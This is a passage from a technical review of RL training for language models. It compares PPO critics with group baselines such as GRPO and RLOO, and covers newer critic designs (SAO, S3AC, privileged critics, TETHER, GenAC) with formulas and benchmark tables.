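Their alternative builds each prediction from changes. When the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives the effect of a token $y_t$ on the log-odds of success:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(y_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

If the value is 0.5 and the policy is three times as likely to write a certain token in responses that succeed as in responses that fail, that token raises the odds of success from 1 to 3 and the value from 0.5 to 0.75. The new critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the same outcomes as before, with a loss suited to probabilities. The number for each token now affects every later prediction, so two neighbouring tokens no longer receive the same training signal.

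With the policy frozen, this critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The trained policy improved much more. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.5% to 45.9%, although replacing only the loss gave part of that gain. The two-point improvement in predicting direction seems too small to explain the full gain. The new critic's advantages also had the right sign more often, by 15 to 20 points, so better overall levels may have mattered more than better tracking of individual changes.

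The strength of the baseline also matters. In the SP3O experiments, which used the same base model and nearly the same tests, ordinary PPO scored 48.5%, higher than the 45.9% the improved method scored here. The training problems differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the choice of data and settings can evidently matter as much as the design of the critic.

### The moving target

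The critic's labels are easy to produce, but they go out of date because value depends on the policy, which PPO changes at every update. Once the policy has improved, an old rollout becomes a misleading training example for the critic. A reward model, by contrast, can keep learning from an old comparison because the better answer stays better.

This forces a compromise between noise and delay. If the policy's success rate from a certain kind of prefix rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over 100 updates, a critic that in effect averages outcomes over the last 50 updates will lag about 25 updates behind and predict a value 0.05 too low. Averaging over only the last 10 updates would reduce the underestimate to 0.01, but with a fifth as many outcomes, the standard error would more than double.

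Developers usually set a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* used a rate four times the policy's, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* ten times and *T1* fifteen times. A high learning rate gives more weight to recent outcomes, which reduces the critic's lag but makes its estimates noisier.

Changes in the policy during training don't explain most of the critic's failure. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained an ordinary critic on its responses, the critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time, no better than early in normal training. Enlarging the network doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Shan and colleagues fitted critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to one frozen policy and found similar errors at every size.

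Policy changes may still make the critic's generalisation worse, because its agreement with the sampled direction fell by over four points during normal training. Part of that fall may come from a change in which comparisons the test included. As the policy improved, more points had neighbours with identical sampled values, and the researchers excluded those. The share of usable comparisons fell from 68% to 49%, and the remaining ones may have been harder.

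### Preference rewards

These diagnoses come from mathematics problems and one maze game, with rewards of 0 or 1 and policies of at most 8 billion parameters. None of the studies sampled continuations from chat responses and scored them with a reward model. The closest evidence is the rubric experiment in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, but that experiment did not test whether the critic could assign credit within a response.

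Some features of RLHF should make the critic's task easier. Chat answers are often a few hundred tokens long, so fewer tokens separate a prefix from its reward. A graded score can also carry more information than a pass or a fail. A gap of 0.4 in a Bradley–Terry score corresponds to a 60% preference. If the scores of continuations from one prefix had a standard deviation of 1, it would take 25 continuations instead of 100 to tell apart two prefixes whose values differ by 0.4, with the gap again twice the standard error. A flat prediction also does less harm when the true value is nearly flat, and the quality of an essay may change gradually as the policy writes it, whereas one wrong step can ruin a proof.

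Other features of RLHF should make the critic's task harder. The score still arrives only at the end of the response, so the variance penalty still applies, although per-token KL penalties make the targets differ slightly. As the policy moves into text that the reward model scores inaccurately, the critic also has to learn the reward model's mistakes, and it may have seen few similar responses before.

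Checking this would take fairly little compute and no new human labels. Sampling 100 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in a 500-token answer takes about 250,000 tokens, and the reward model can score them all.

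## Improving the critic with more data, extra information or written reasoning

Ordinary critics can usually tell easy prompts from hard ones but judge individual steps poorly. Some researchers attribute this to the responses used to pretrain the critic, and use more or better ones. Others point out that a critic often has to solve a problem before it can judge a partial solution, so they give it the answer. A third explanation is that one pass through the network is too little computation, in which case the critic may do better if it reasons in writing first. Almost all the experiments use verifiable rewards.

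### A larger pretraining set

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) describes SAO, a method for training agents, which are models that work over many turns and call tools such as a Python interpreter. Some agent rollouts take far longer than others, and a group baseline can't be computed until the slowest response in the group is complete. By then the policy has changed. SAO samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete, so the baseline has to come from the critic.

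Researchers at Tsinghua University pretrained the critic on more responses than usual and updated it twice for every policy update during reinforcement learning. They also froze its attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, because most of the critic's unstable gradients came from them. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python and compared several versions of the method.

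| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| No critic, average of each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with SAO's filter for outdated tokens | 93.5 | 70.8 |

Freezing the attention layers gained nearly seven points on AIME but almost nothing on BeyondAIME, where the second critic update mattered more. The SAO researchers call the larger pretraining set essential, but they report neither its size nor a run without it. Their comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because both methods trained on 128 responses at a time, but SAO's came from 128 prompts and GRPO's from 16.

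One of their experiments comes closer to human feedback. A language model judged short pieces of writing and gave a reward of 1 only if a piece was good and in the favoured style. The researchers changed the favoured style during training, from cute to theatrical to classical. The policy adapted faster with the critic than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards for the old style. The averaged baseline also ignored the prompt, so it was easy to beat.

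### SAO without its pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, rebuilt the method without it, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their critic started as a copy of the policy with a new last layer, and trained for only ten steps before the policy began to learn. They also developed a fix, Li²SAO. The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME problems, which the policy attempted directly or with Python.

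| Average accuracy (%) | Direct, step 100 | Direct, step 500 | Python, step 100 | Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| SAO without the pretrained critic | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Without pretraining, SAO started well behind GRPO on both tasks and later overtook it on the Python task. Bai and colleagues blame the untrained critic, whose explained variance was about −3 on the direct task and −5 on the Python task when policy updates began. The Python results fit this explanation, since the policy caught up as explained variance rose to about 0.4.

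The direct results fit less well because their policy's training accuracy fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive, and the gap in test accuracy was larger at step 200 than at step 100. The study also used a much smaller model than the original work, so it does not measure how much SAO's pretraining contributed.

Li²SAO starts with eight responses per prompt. The policy trains with a group baseline, and the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group's average. Subtracting the group average stops the critic from reducing its loss simply by learning how hard each prompt is. The method drops groups in which every response earned the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and a prefix has value $V$, the best prediction with $n$ responses is then

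$$F(s) = \frac{(1-\tfrac1n)\,(V-p)}{1-p^{\,n-1}V-(1-p)^{n-1}(1-V)}$$

This is zero when the prefix has the same value as the prompt alone, and it rises with $V$. With eight responses and $p = 0.5$, the prediction for a prefix with value 0.8 is about 0.26.

The method also leaves out the tokens that a successful and a failed response share before they diverge, and it adds a loss that penalizes the critic for ranking a failed response above a successful one. Once the critic ranks enough pairs correctly and its explained variance within groups passes 0.2, training switches permanently to one response per prompt. The critic then has to predict the whole reward, including the prompt difficulty that its earlier targets left out. Li²SAO finished ahead of both other methods despite this change of target.

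### Long, correct responses

*S3AC* (October 2026) argues that a large pretraining set can still lack the responses that matter. It compares responses sampled from a 35-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5% were correct under the initial policy and 62% were correct after 1,600 policy updates. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses would learn that very long responses almost always fail, so it would badly underestimate their chance of being correct later in training.

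The researchers therefore pretrained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. The drawback is that value depends on the policy. If the critic were trained on equal numbers of long responses from the two policies above and could not tell the policies apart, it would predict about 33% for both. To predict more accurately, it has to detect stronger reasoning from the text.

The critic with broader data had higher explained variance early in training, though the other critic gradually caught up. After 1,600 updates, the policies averaged 80.8 and 79.9 on seven benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the broader set also contained five times as many responses and nearly ten times as many tokens. The stronger policies came from earlier experiments, so a developer training a model for the first time would not have them.

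S3AC also raises the limit above which training software shrinks the critic's gradients. The new last layer has only 2,048 parameters, but it accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates, which made the software shrink the updates to the rest of the network too. With the limit raised from 1 to 10, the software shrank 12.5% of updates instead of 99.7%, but the final loss stayed at 0.20.

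The critic's prediction for a bare prompt is also an estimate of difficulty, and S3AC uses it to choose prompts. If $\hat p$ is the estimated success rate, combining the critic's prediction with past results, the method accepts a prompt with probability

$$a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

With $a_{\min} = 0.3$, prompt selection always accepts a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but accepts only a third of those that the policy solves 99% of the time. On the 35-billion-parameter model, with eight responses per prompt, prompt selection raised S3AC's average score from 79.0 to 80.5. An improved version of GRPO scored 76.4, so prompt selection explains less than half of S3AC's lead. On a 397-billion-parameter model, S3AC scored 87.3 without prompt selection, while the same version of GRPO scored 85.1. S3AC took 27–40% more time per policy update.

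### Two small critics

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the computation the critic requires. They found that a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one. Adding a second critic and averaging the predictions helped little at first. Both critics had started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same responses, so they made nearly the same predictions.

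AsyPPO gives each critic a separate half of the responses to every prompt. Both critics train on all the prompts, because critics that learn from different questions can drift apart and destabilise the policy. With this split, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy. Two 4-billion-parameter critics worked better, and the policy scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO. AsyPPO also used about 20% less peak memory than PPO with a full-sized critic.

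Dividing the responses between two critics adds no evidence. Each critic learns from half as many outcomes, which roughly doubles the variance of its sampling error, and averaging two independent critics only restores the variance of one critic trained on all the responses. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from averaging out other errors that the two networks do not share. Some of AsyPPO's improvement also comes from skipping policy updates for the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, which alone gained about 6 points in a test that reused each response four times. The method worked best with 32 responses per prompt, so it loses the advantage of a critic that can work with a single response.

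### Information hidden from the policy

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. Researchers call a critic that uses such information *privileged*.

The extra information $z$ must not depend on the token whose advantage the critic helps to compute. The baseline proof then still holds:

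$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big]=0 \quad \text{if } z \text{ and } y_t \text{ are independent given } s_t$$

A reference answer meets this condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The response's own reward and any error messages it later triggers don't meet it, because both depend on what the policy writes now.

Giving a real critic a reference answer or other responses to the same prompt may improve its estimates a lot, because it no longer has to infer the answer or the prompt's difficulty. A perfect critic would not benefit, because this information does not change a prefix's true value. The prompt already determines the answer, and the policy samples each response independently.

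The idea comes from robotics and games, where a simulator can give the critic information that the robot's camera misses. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reports that early versions gave biased policy gradients, and that later researchers removed the bias by giving the critic both the hidden state and the history of observations. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the unbiased method to critics that receive only partial information about the hidden state. A language model's critic normally reads the whole prefix, so it already has the history.

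### Le Critique

In August 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI tested privileged critics, which are given extra information, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used $\lambda = 1$, so the extra information could help only by making the baseline more accurate.

| Task | Extra input to the critic | Ordinary critic compared with the group average | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|
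| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of generated puzzles | Reference answer | Better | Best, by a small margin |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | The other three responses and their rewards | Slightly worse | Best |
| Sudoku, filling one cell per turn | The solved grid | Worse | Best, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

Seeing the answer helps a critic in Sudoku, for example, because a number can obey every visible rule and still make the puzzle impossible to finish. An ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle within a single prediction to detect such a mistake, while a privileged critic only has to compare the number with the solved grid.

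The CodeIO result matters most for RLHF, because human preference data rarely includes reference answers. A developer who samples more than one response per prompt already has other responses and their reward-model scores. However, the rewards in this experiment came from automatic checks rather than a reward model.

These scores are rewards measured during training, and there was no separate test set. The runs with a critic also used 1.5 to 2 times as many GPUs as those with a group average. The comparison between the ordinary and privileged critics is fairer because both used the same hardware and settings.

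In a further test on Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues lowered the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.99989, and rewards rose with both kinds of critic. At this value, the outcome after 8,192 tokens still has 40% of the weight in the first token's advantage that it would have at $\lambda = 1$. Experiments that compare only 0.95 with 1 do not test this setting.

### TETHER

An ordinary critic can be worse than a group average, especially early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore proposed TETHER, which mixes the two. If $B$ is the average reward of the *other* responses to the prompt, the baseline is

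$$b = (1-\rho)\,B + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \rho^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-B)(V_\phi-B)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi-B)^2\big]}$$

The best weight $\rho^*$ is the value from 0 to 1 that minimizes the mixture's squared error in predicting rewards. Suppose the errors of the group average and the critic are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.06 and 0.03. The best weight on the critic is then 2/3, and the mixture's error variance is 0.02, lower than that of either alone.

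Training starts with $\rho = 0$. After each batch, TETHER fits a new weight and blends it into a running average. It uses the updated average only for the next batch, because a weight fitted to a response's own reward would break the condition for an unbiased baseline. EVPO, described earlier, instead switches completely between the critic and the group average, depending on whether explained variance is positive.

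TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs in the language Lean, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. Surprisingly, the final weight on the critic was largest on Sudoku. The researchers suspect that relying on a poor critic early does lasting damage. That would explain why the ordinary critic did so badly on Sudoku, but it explains less well why TETHER also fell short, since TETHER began with the group average. One possible reason is that $\rho$ is chosen to minimise the error in predicting rewards, without accounting for how strongly each token affects the policy's parameters, so a better prediction can still produce a noisier update.

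### Faster learning and earlier overfitting

A better critic can also contribute to overfitting. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* gave its critic the reference answers to the 1,460 problems the model could already solve. Explained variance rose, and training rewards improved faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster, but peaked earlier and then declined.

The policy still saw only the problems, so this does not mean that the answers leaked to it. A policy that learns faster on a small set of familiar problems also starts to overfit sooner. Le Critique reports only training rewards, which could not have revealed this. A developer with a privileged critic and few prompts would need a separate test set to decide when to stop training.

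### Larger critics that did not improve

In April 2026, Shan and colleagues argued that the design of ordinary critics limits their accuracy. Their evidence is the test mentioned earlier, in which critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters predicted the success of a frozen 8-billion-parameter policy with similar errors at every size. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size and repeated each run with ten random seeds. To measure the errors, they estimated the values of 14,190 prefixes by sampling 16 continuations from each.

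At every size, the error varied sharply between seeds. Shan and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in how these critics compute their predictions.

### The complexity argument

An ordinary critic outputs a value after a fixed number of layers, however complicated the prefix is. Theorists have shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. This class therefore excludes computations that need many steps in sequence. Most theorists believe that $\mathrm{P}$, the class of problems that a step-by-step program can solve in polynomial time, is larger than $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved this.

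Shan and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Guhao Feng and Han Zhong, who constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in $\mathrm{P}$. If $\mathrm{P}$ differs from $\mathrm{TC}^0$, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute all of these values, and making it wider will not help. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit because each new token lets the model build on its earlier work. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve every problem in $\mathrm{P}$.

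The theorem concerns the hardest cases in a specially constructed family, as inputs grow without limit, so it does not prove that ordinary critics fail on mathematics problems for this reason. Real prefixes may be easier, and training runs cap their length. A critic also needs only approximate values to reduce noise. The theorem is about values under the best possible policy, whereas a critic predicts the success of the current policy, which a program can estimate by sampling continuations.

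The experiment is also inconclusive. Errors differed widely between seeds, which suggests that training often fails to find the best predictions the network could make. If the network's design set the limit, different seeds should reach similar errors. Having too few outcomes to train on could also limit critics of every size.

Other studies found that larger critics help. Liu and colleagues found that policies reached higher peak scores as they enlarged AsyPPO's critics from 0.6 billion parameters. In S3AC, a 397-billion-parameter critic reached a lower loss than a 35-billion-parameter one, although the larger critic also trained on more data and predicted a different policy's success.

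### A critic that reasons in writing

Shan and colleagues built Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), in which the critic writes out its reasoning before it predicts. The critic keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. Software divides each response into segments of about 120 tokens, and after each segment the critic reads the problem and the solution so far. It assesses the difficulty, looks for progress and mistakes, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the predicted chance of success.

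The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate. An ordinary critic can adapt to changes in the policy only through updates to its parameters, while this critic also receives information about some of those changes in its prompt.

The researchers first trained the critic to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$ for a prediction $\hat v$ when the policy's response earned $r$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the critic's average reward is

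$$1 - p(1-p) - (p-\hat v)^2$$

which is highest when the critic predicts $p$. For a prefix with a 30% chance, predicting 3 out of 10 earns 0.79 on average, and predicting 0 earns 0.70. Rounding to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error, but it can hide small differences between steps.

The trained 8-billion-parameter critic predicted the policy's success more accurately than GPT-5, so general ability was not enough to predict it well. With information about the policy, the critic's mean squared error was 0.051 and GPT-5's was 0.129. Without that information, the errors were 0.058 and 0.164, respectively. Skipping the imitation stage raised the critic's error only to 0.056, so most of its accuracy came from training on the policy's own outcomes.

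The trained critic was also better than an ordinary critic at choosing among possible next segments. With two candidates, it picked the better one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary critic. With eight, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Some of the trained critic's mistakes may reflect sampling noise in the reference values.

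### Unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues then tested both critics on datasets that they considered increasingly unlike the training problems.

| Dataset | Difference from training data | Ordinary critic's squared error | Reasoning critic's squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
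| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The reasoning critic was more accurate on every dataset, and its relative advantage was larger on the unfamiliar ones. This suggests it relies less on patterns specific to the training problems. However, both critics did better on AIME than on familiar problems, probably because the policy fails most AIME problems, so a low prediction is usually right. The largest absolute improvement was on MATH-500, which the researchers considered only mildly different from the training problems.

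### Policy results and cost

After 200 training steps, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests. Three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic averaged 50.4% to 51.2%, and three with GRPO averaged 49.5% to 50.2%. Shan and colleagues report only one run with GenAC, so its lead over the ordinary critic, about one point on average, is uncertain. Nearly all of that lead came from the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions. On the other four tests, the two kinds of critic led to scores within about half a point of each other.

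A modest gain is unsurprising. The runs used $\lambda = 1$, so a more accurate critic could only make the updates less noisy. Each prompt also had eight responses, and their average reward already gave a good estimate of the prompt's difficulty.

The added cost is considerable. For each segment of 120 tokens, the critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, so it processes 3.5 times as many tokens as the policy generates. Shan and colleagues count 10 units of computation per policy token for GRPO, and 8 more for each token the critic processes. This gives

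$$\frac{10+8\times3.5}{10+8} \approx 2.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10+8\times3.5}{10} = 3.8$$

times the computation of PPO and GRPO, respectively, per iteration. The estimate counts each response only once, although the critic needs the preceding text again for every segment. Software that does not reuse the earlier computation would cost more.

Making five predictions per response instead of 33 would reduce the estimated computation from 3.8 to 2.1 times that of GRPO, but the researchers did not test whether the policy would learn as well. They also compared the methods after equal numbers of training steps, without using the extra computation to give GRPO more responses or longer training.

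## Training without a critic, and when a critic is worth its cost

Critics are best at predicting how hard a prompt is, which a developer can measure without one. The developer samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy, and their average reward replaces the critic's prediction. This *group baseline* needs no second large network and avoids the critic's errors, but it gives every token in a response the same credit.

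### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Suppose the policy generates $K$ responses to a prompt, and they receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ with average $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average of the other responses' rewards from each reward. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average, $\bar R$, and divides the result by $\sigma_R$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division.

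$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i-\bar R$$

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Excluding the first response, the rewards average 1/3. All four rewards average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
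| RLOO | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Every token in a successful response gets the same positive advantage. If the response contains a mistake that the policy later repaired, the update reinforces the mistake as strongly as the repair. The policy can still learn to avoid the mistake, but only because responses that contain it fail more often across many groups.

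RLOO's advantage is Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, so the two differ only in scale when the group size $K$ is fixed. Dr. GRPO's baseline includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on that reward. This is harmless because it only multiplies the average gradient by $1-1/K$ and leaves its direction unchanged.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts. When a share $\hat p$ of the responses succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. With one success in eight it is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the factor at up to ten for groups of 64 to 128. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are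 Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces to earlier work. The slope of that function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is 2 when the policy solves a prompt half the time and 10 when it solves it 1% or 99% of the time. Extra weight on very hard prompts may be useful, but GRPO gives the same extra weight to prompts the policy has almost mastered.

Dividing by the standard deviation could matter more with a learned reward model. When rewards are 0 or 1, a group of 16 responses that includes both has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, but with continuous scores it can be arbitrarily close to zero. Responses scored 0.500 and 0.502 would get advantages as large as responses scored −2 and 2, even if the small gap is just noise in the reward model. Wei and colleagues saw this effect in one version of a pole-balancing task with continuous rewards, where the standard deviations of groups came to differ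 by a factor of more than 600 and GRPO performed worse than Dr. GRPO.

The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. If a wrong answer of 100 tokens and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the length. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on test problems. The researchers found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, so removing the critic did not create the problem.

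### What a group saves and what it costs

Dropping the critic saves the most memory because the critic is one of PPO's two trained networks, so it needs room for gradients and optimizer states as well as parameters. VinePPO saved 112 gigabytes by dropping a 7-billion-parameter critic, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter critic would take about 512 gigabytes. With automatic checks and no KL penalty, a critic-free run needs no reward model or reference model either, so the policy is the only network left.

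A group average also cannot bias the policy the way a bootstrapped critic can. It is noisy, but less so than one might expect. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of RLOO's advantage is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

and a baseline equal to the prompt's exact value would give $p(1-p)$. The noise from estimating the baseline therefore adds 33% to the variance with four responses and 7% with sixteen. To do much better than a group of sixteen, a critic has to predict how the chance of success changes *within* a response, which is where ordinary critics are weakest.

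Group averages also suit reward models trained on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the overall level of the scores on each prompt arbitrary. Subtracting the group average removes that level exactly, whereas a critic has to learn it from data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, makes a similar point about the method's fit with reward models.

However, sampling a group of responses for each prompt means fewer prompts fit in a batch. A batch of 512 responses covers 512 prompts with one response each, but only 32 with sixteen each. Some groups also provide no learning signal, because the advantages are all zero when every response earns the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight will contain only successes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples others, which keeps the batch full but requires generating more responses.

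Finally, training on a group has to wait for its slowest response, the problem that led the SAO researchers back to a critic. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, avoid both the wait and the critic by generating one response at a time and using the prompt's past success rate as the baseline, with older results given less weight. This requires prompts that recur and a starting estimate for each. Their experiments compare two versions of this method, so they do not show how it compares with a critic. When the SAO researchers tried a similar baseline using each prompt's last eight rewards, it did far worse than their pretrained critic.

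### The argument from pretraining

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest early case for dropping the critic when training on human preferences. It pointed out that researchers had designed PPO for policies that start from random parameters. Those policies act almost arbitrarily at first, so gradient estimates are very noisy and one bad update can ruin the policy. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model, however, puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The paper argued that this makes variance a smaller problem, and that reducing it further isn't worth the bias a critic adds.

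"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. PPO's clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. The paper also argues that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary when the reward model scores only complete responses.

The main comparison used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with policies of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

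| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient, $\lambda = 1$ | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Average of all past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | Group of two | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | Group of four | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

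Direct preference optimisation (DPO), in the last row, also removes the separate reward model. It replaces each response's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Basic DPO samples no new responses, so it learns only from those that people have already compared.

Comparing the second and third rows gives the clearest evidence against the critic, because both methods used one response per prompt and neither bootstrapped. Replacing the critic with a single running average, the same for every prompt, slightly improved the results, so that critic evidently contributed nothing useful, even as a baseline. RLOO's further gains are harder to interpret because it also drew more responses per prompt.

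PPO's low scores seem to come more from a faulty run than from a general weakness of critics. On the Llama dialogues, its responses averaged 16 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. An inaccurate critic combined with bootstrapping can train a policy to stop early, and value pretraining, which was later used to remedy this, was not yet in use. The $\lambda$ experiment is similarly ambiguous, because rewards would rise with $\lambda$ if variance were a minor problem in RLHF or if the critic were simply bad. Ahmadian and colleagues had no human judges and did not check whether any method had begun to exploit the reward model.

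### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because a critic uses memory and computation, and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them with a learned reward model. GRPO raised the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH competition problems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO again for a much larger general model, and DeepSeek later used it to train reasoning in R1.

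An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that the early part of a long response gives little indication of the final reward, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. This is a reason to expect noisy outcomes, but a critic could still predict the value, since it is an average over all continuations. If the policy usually repaired its mistakes, the value would stay nearly flat, and a critic would add little to a group average. But the sampled values in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* often moved sharply within long responses, so a better critic can have plenty to predict.

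The appendix also criticizes PPO's per-token KL penalty because the total penalty grows with response length. With an average penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 10,000-token response loses one point, which equals the reward for a correct answer. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss, so it is not included in the advantages. A developer can make the same change to PPO, or drop the penalty, without removing the critic.

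DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, but came close with $\lambda = 1$. These results suggest that the critic's drawback was the effort of tuning $\lambda$ and the compute needed to run another large network, more than a loss of accuracy.

### Current practice

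After R1, most open projects followed it in training without a critic. Among the early replications listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, DeepScaleR and Mini-R1 used GRPO, while TinyZero and ByteDance's value-pretraining project used PPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of the research literature, found that critic-free methods dominate and that nearly all methods assign credit from observed outcomes without bootstrapping.

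Models published in 2026 include some trained with a critic and some trained without one. The command-line agent T1 and the small language model Limite 1B used critics. Tmax, a recipe for training terminal agents without a critic, samples groups of responses and redraws any group in which all the rewards are equal. Commercial developers often leave the algorithm out of their reports, so these examples don't show which approach is more common in the industry.

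### Alignment and noise scale

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size (the number of responses per policy update). Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that the choice of batch size can determine which method performs better. A larger batch reduces noise but not bias, so it should help GRPO, which has more noise, more than bootstrapped PPO, which has more bias.

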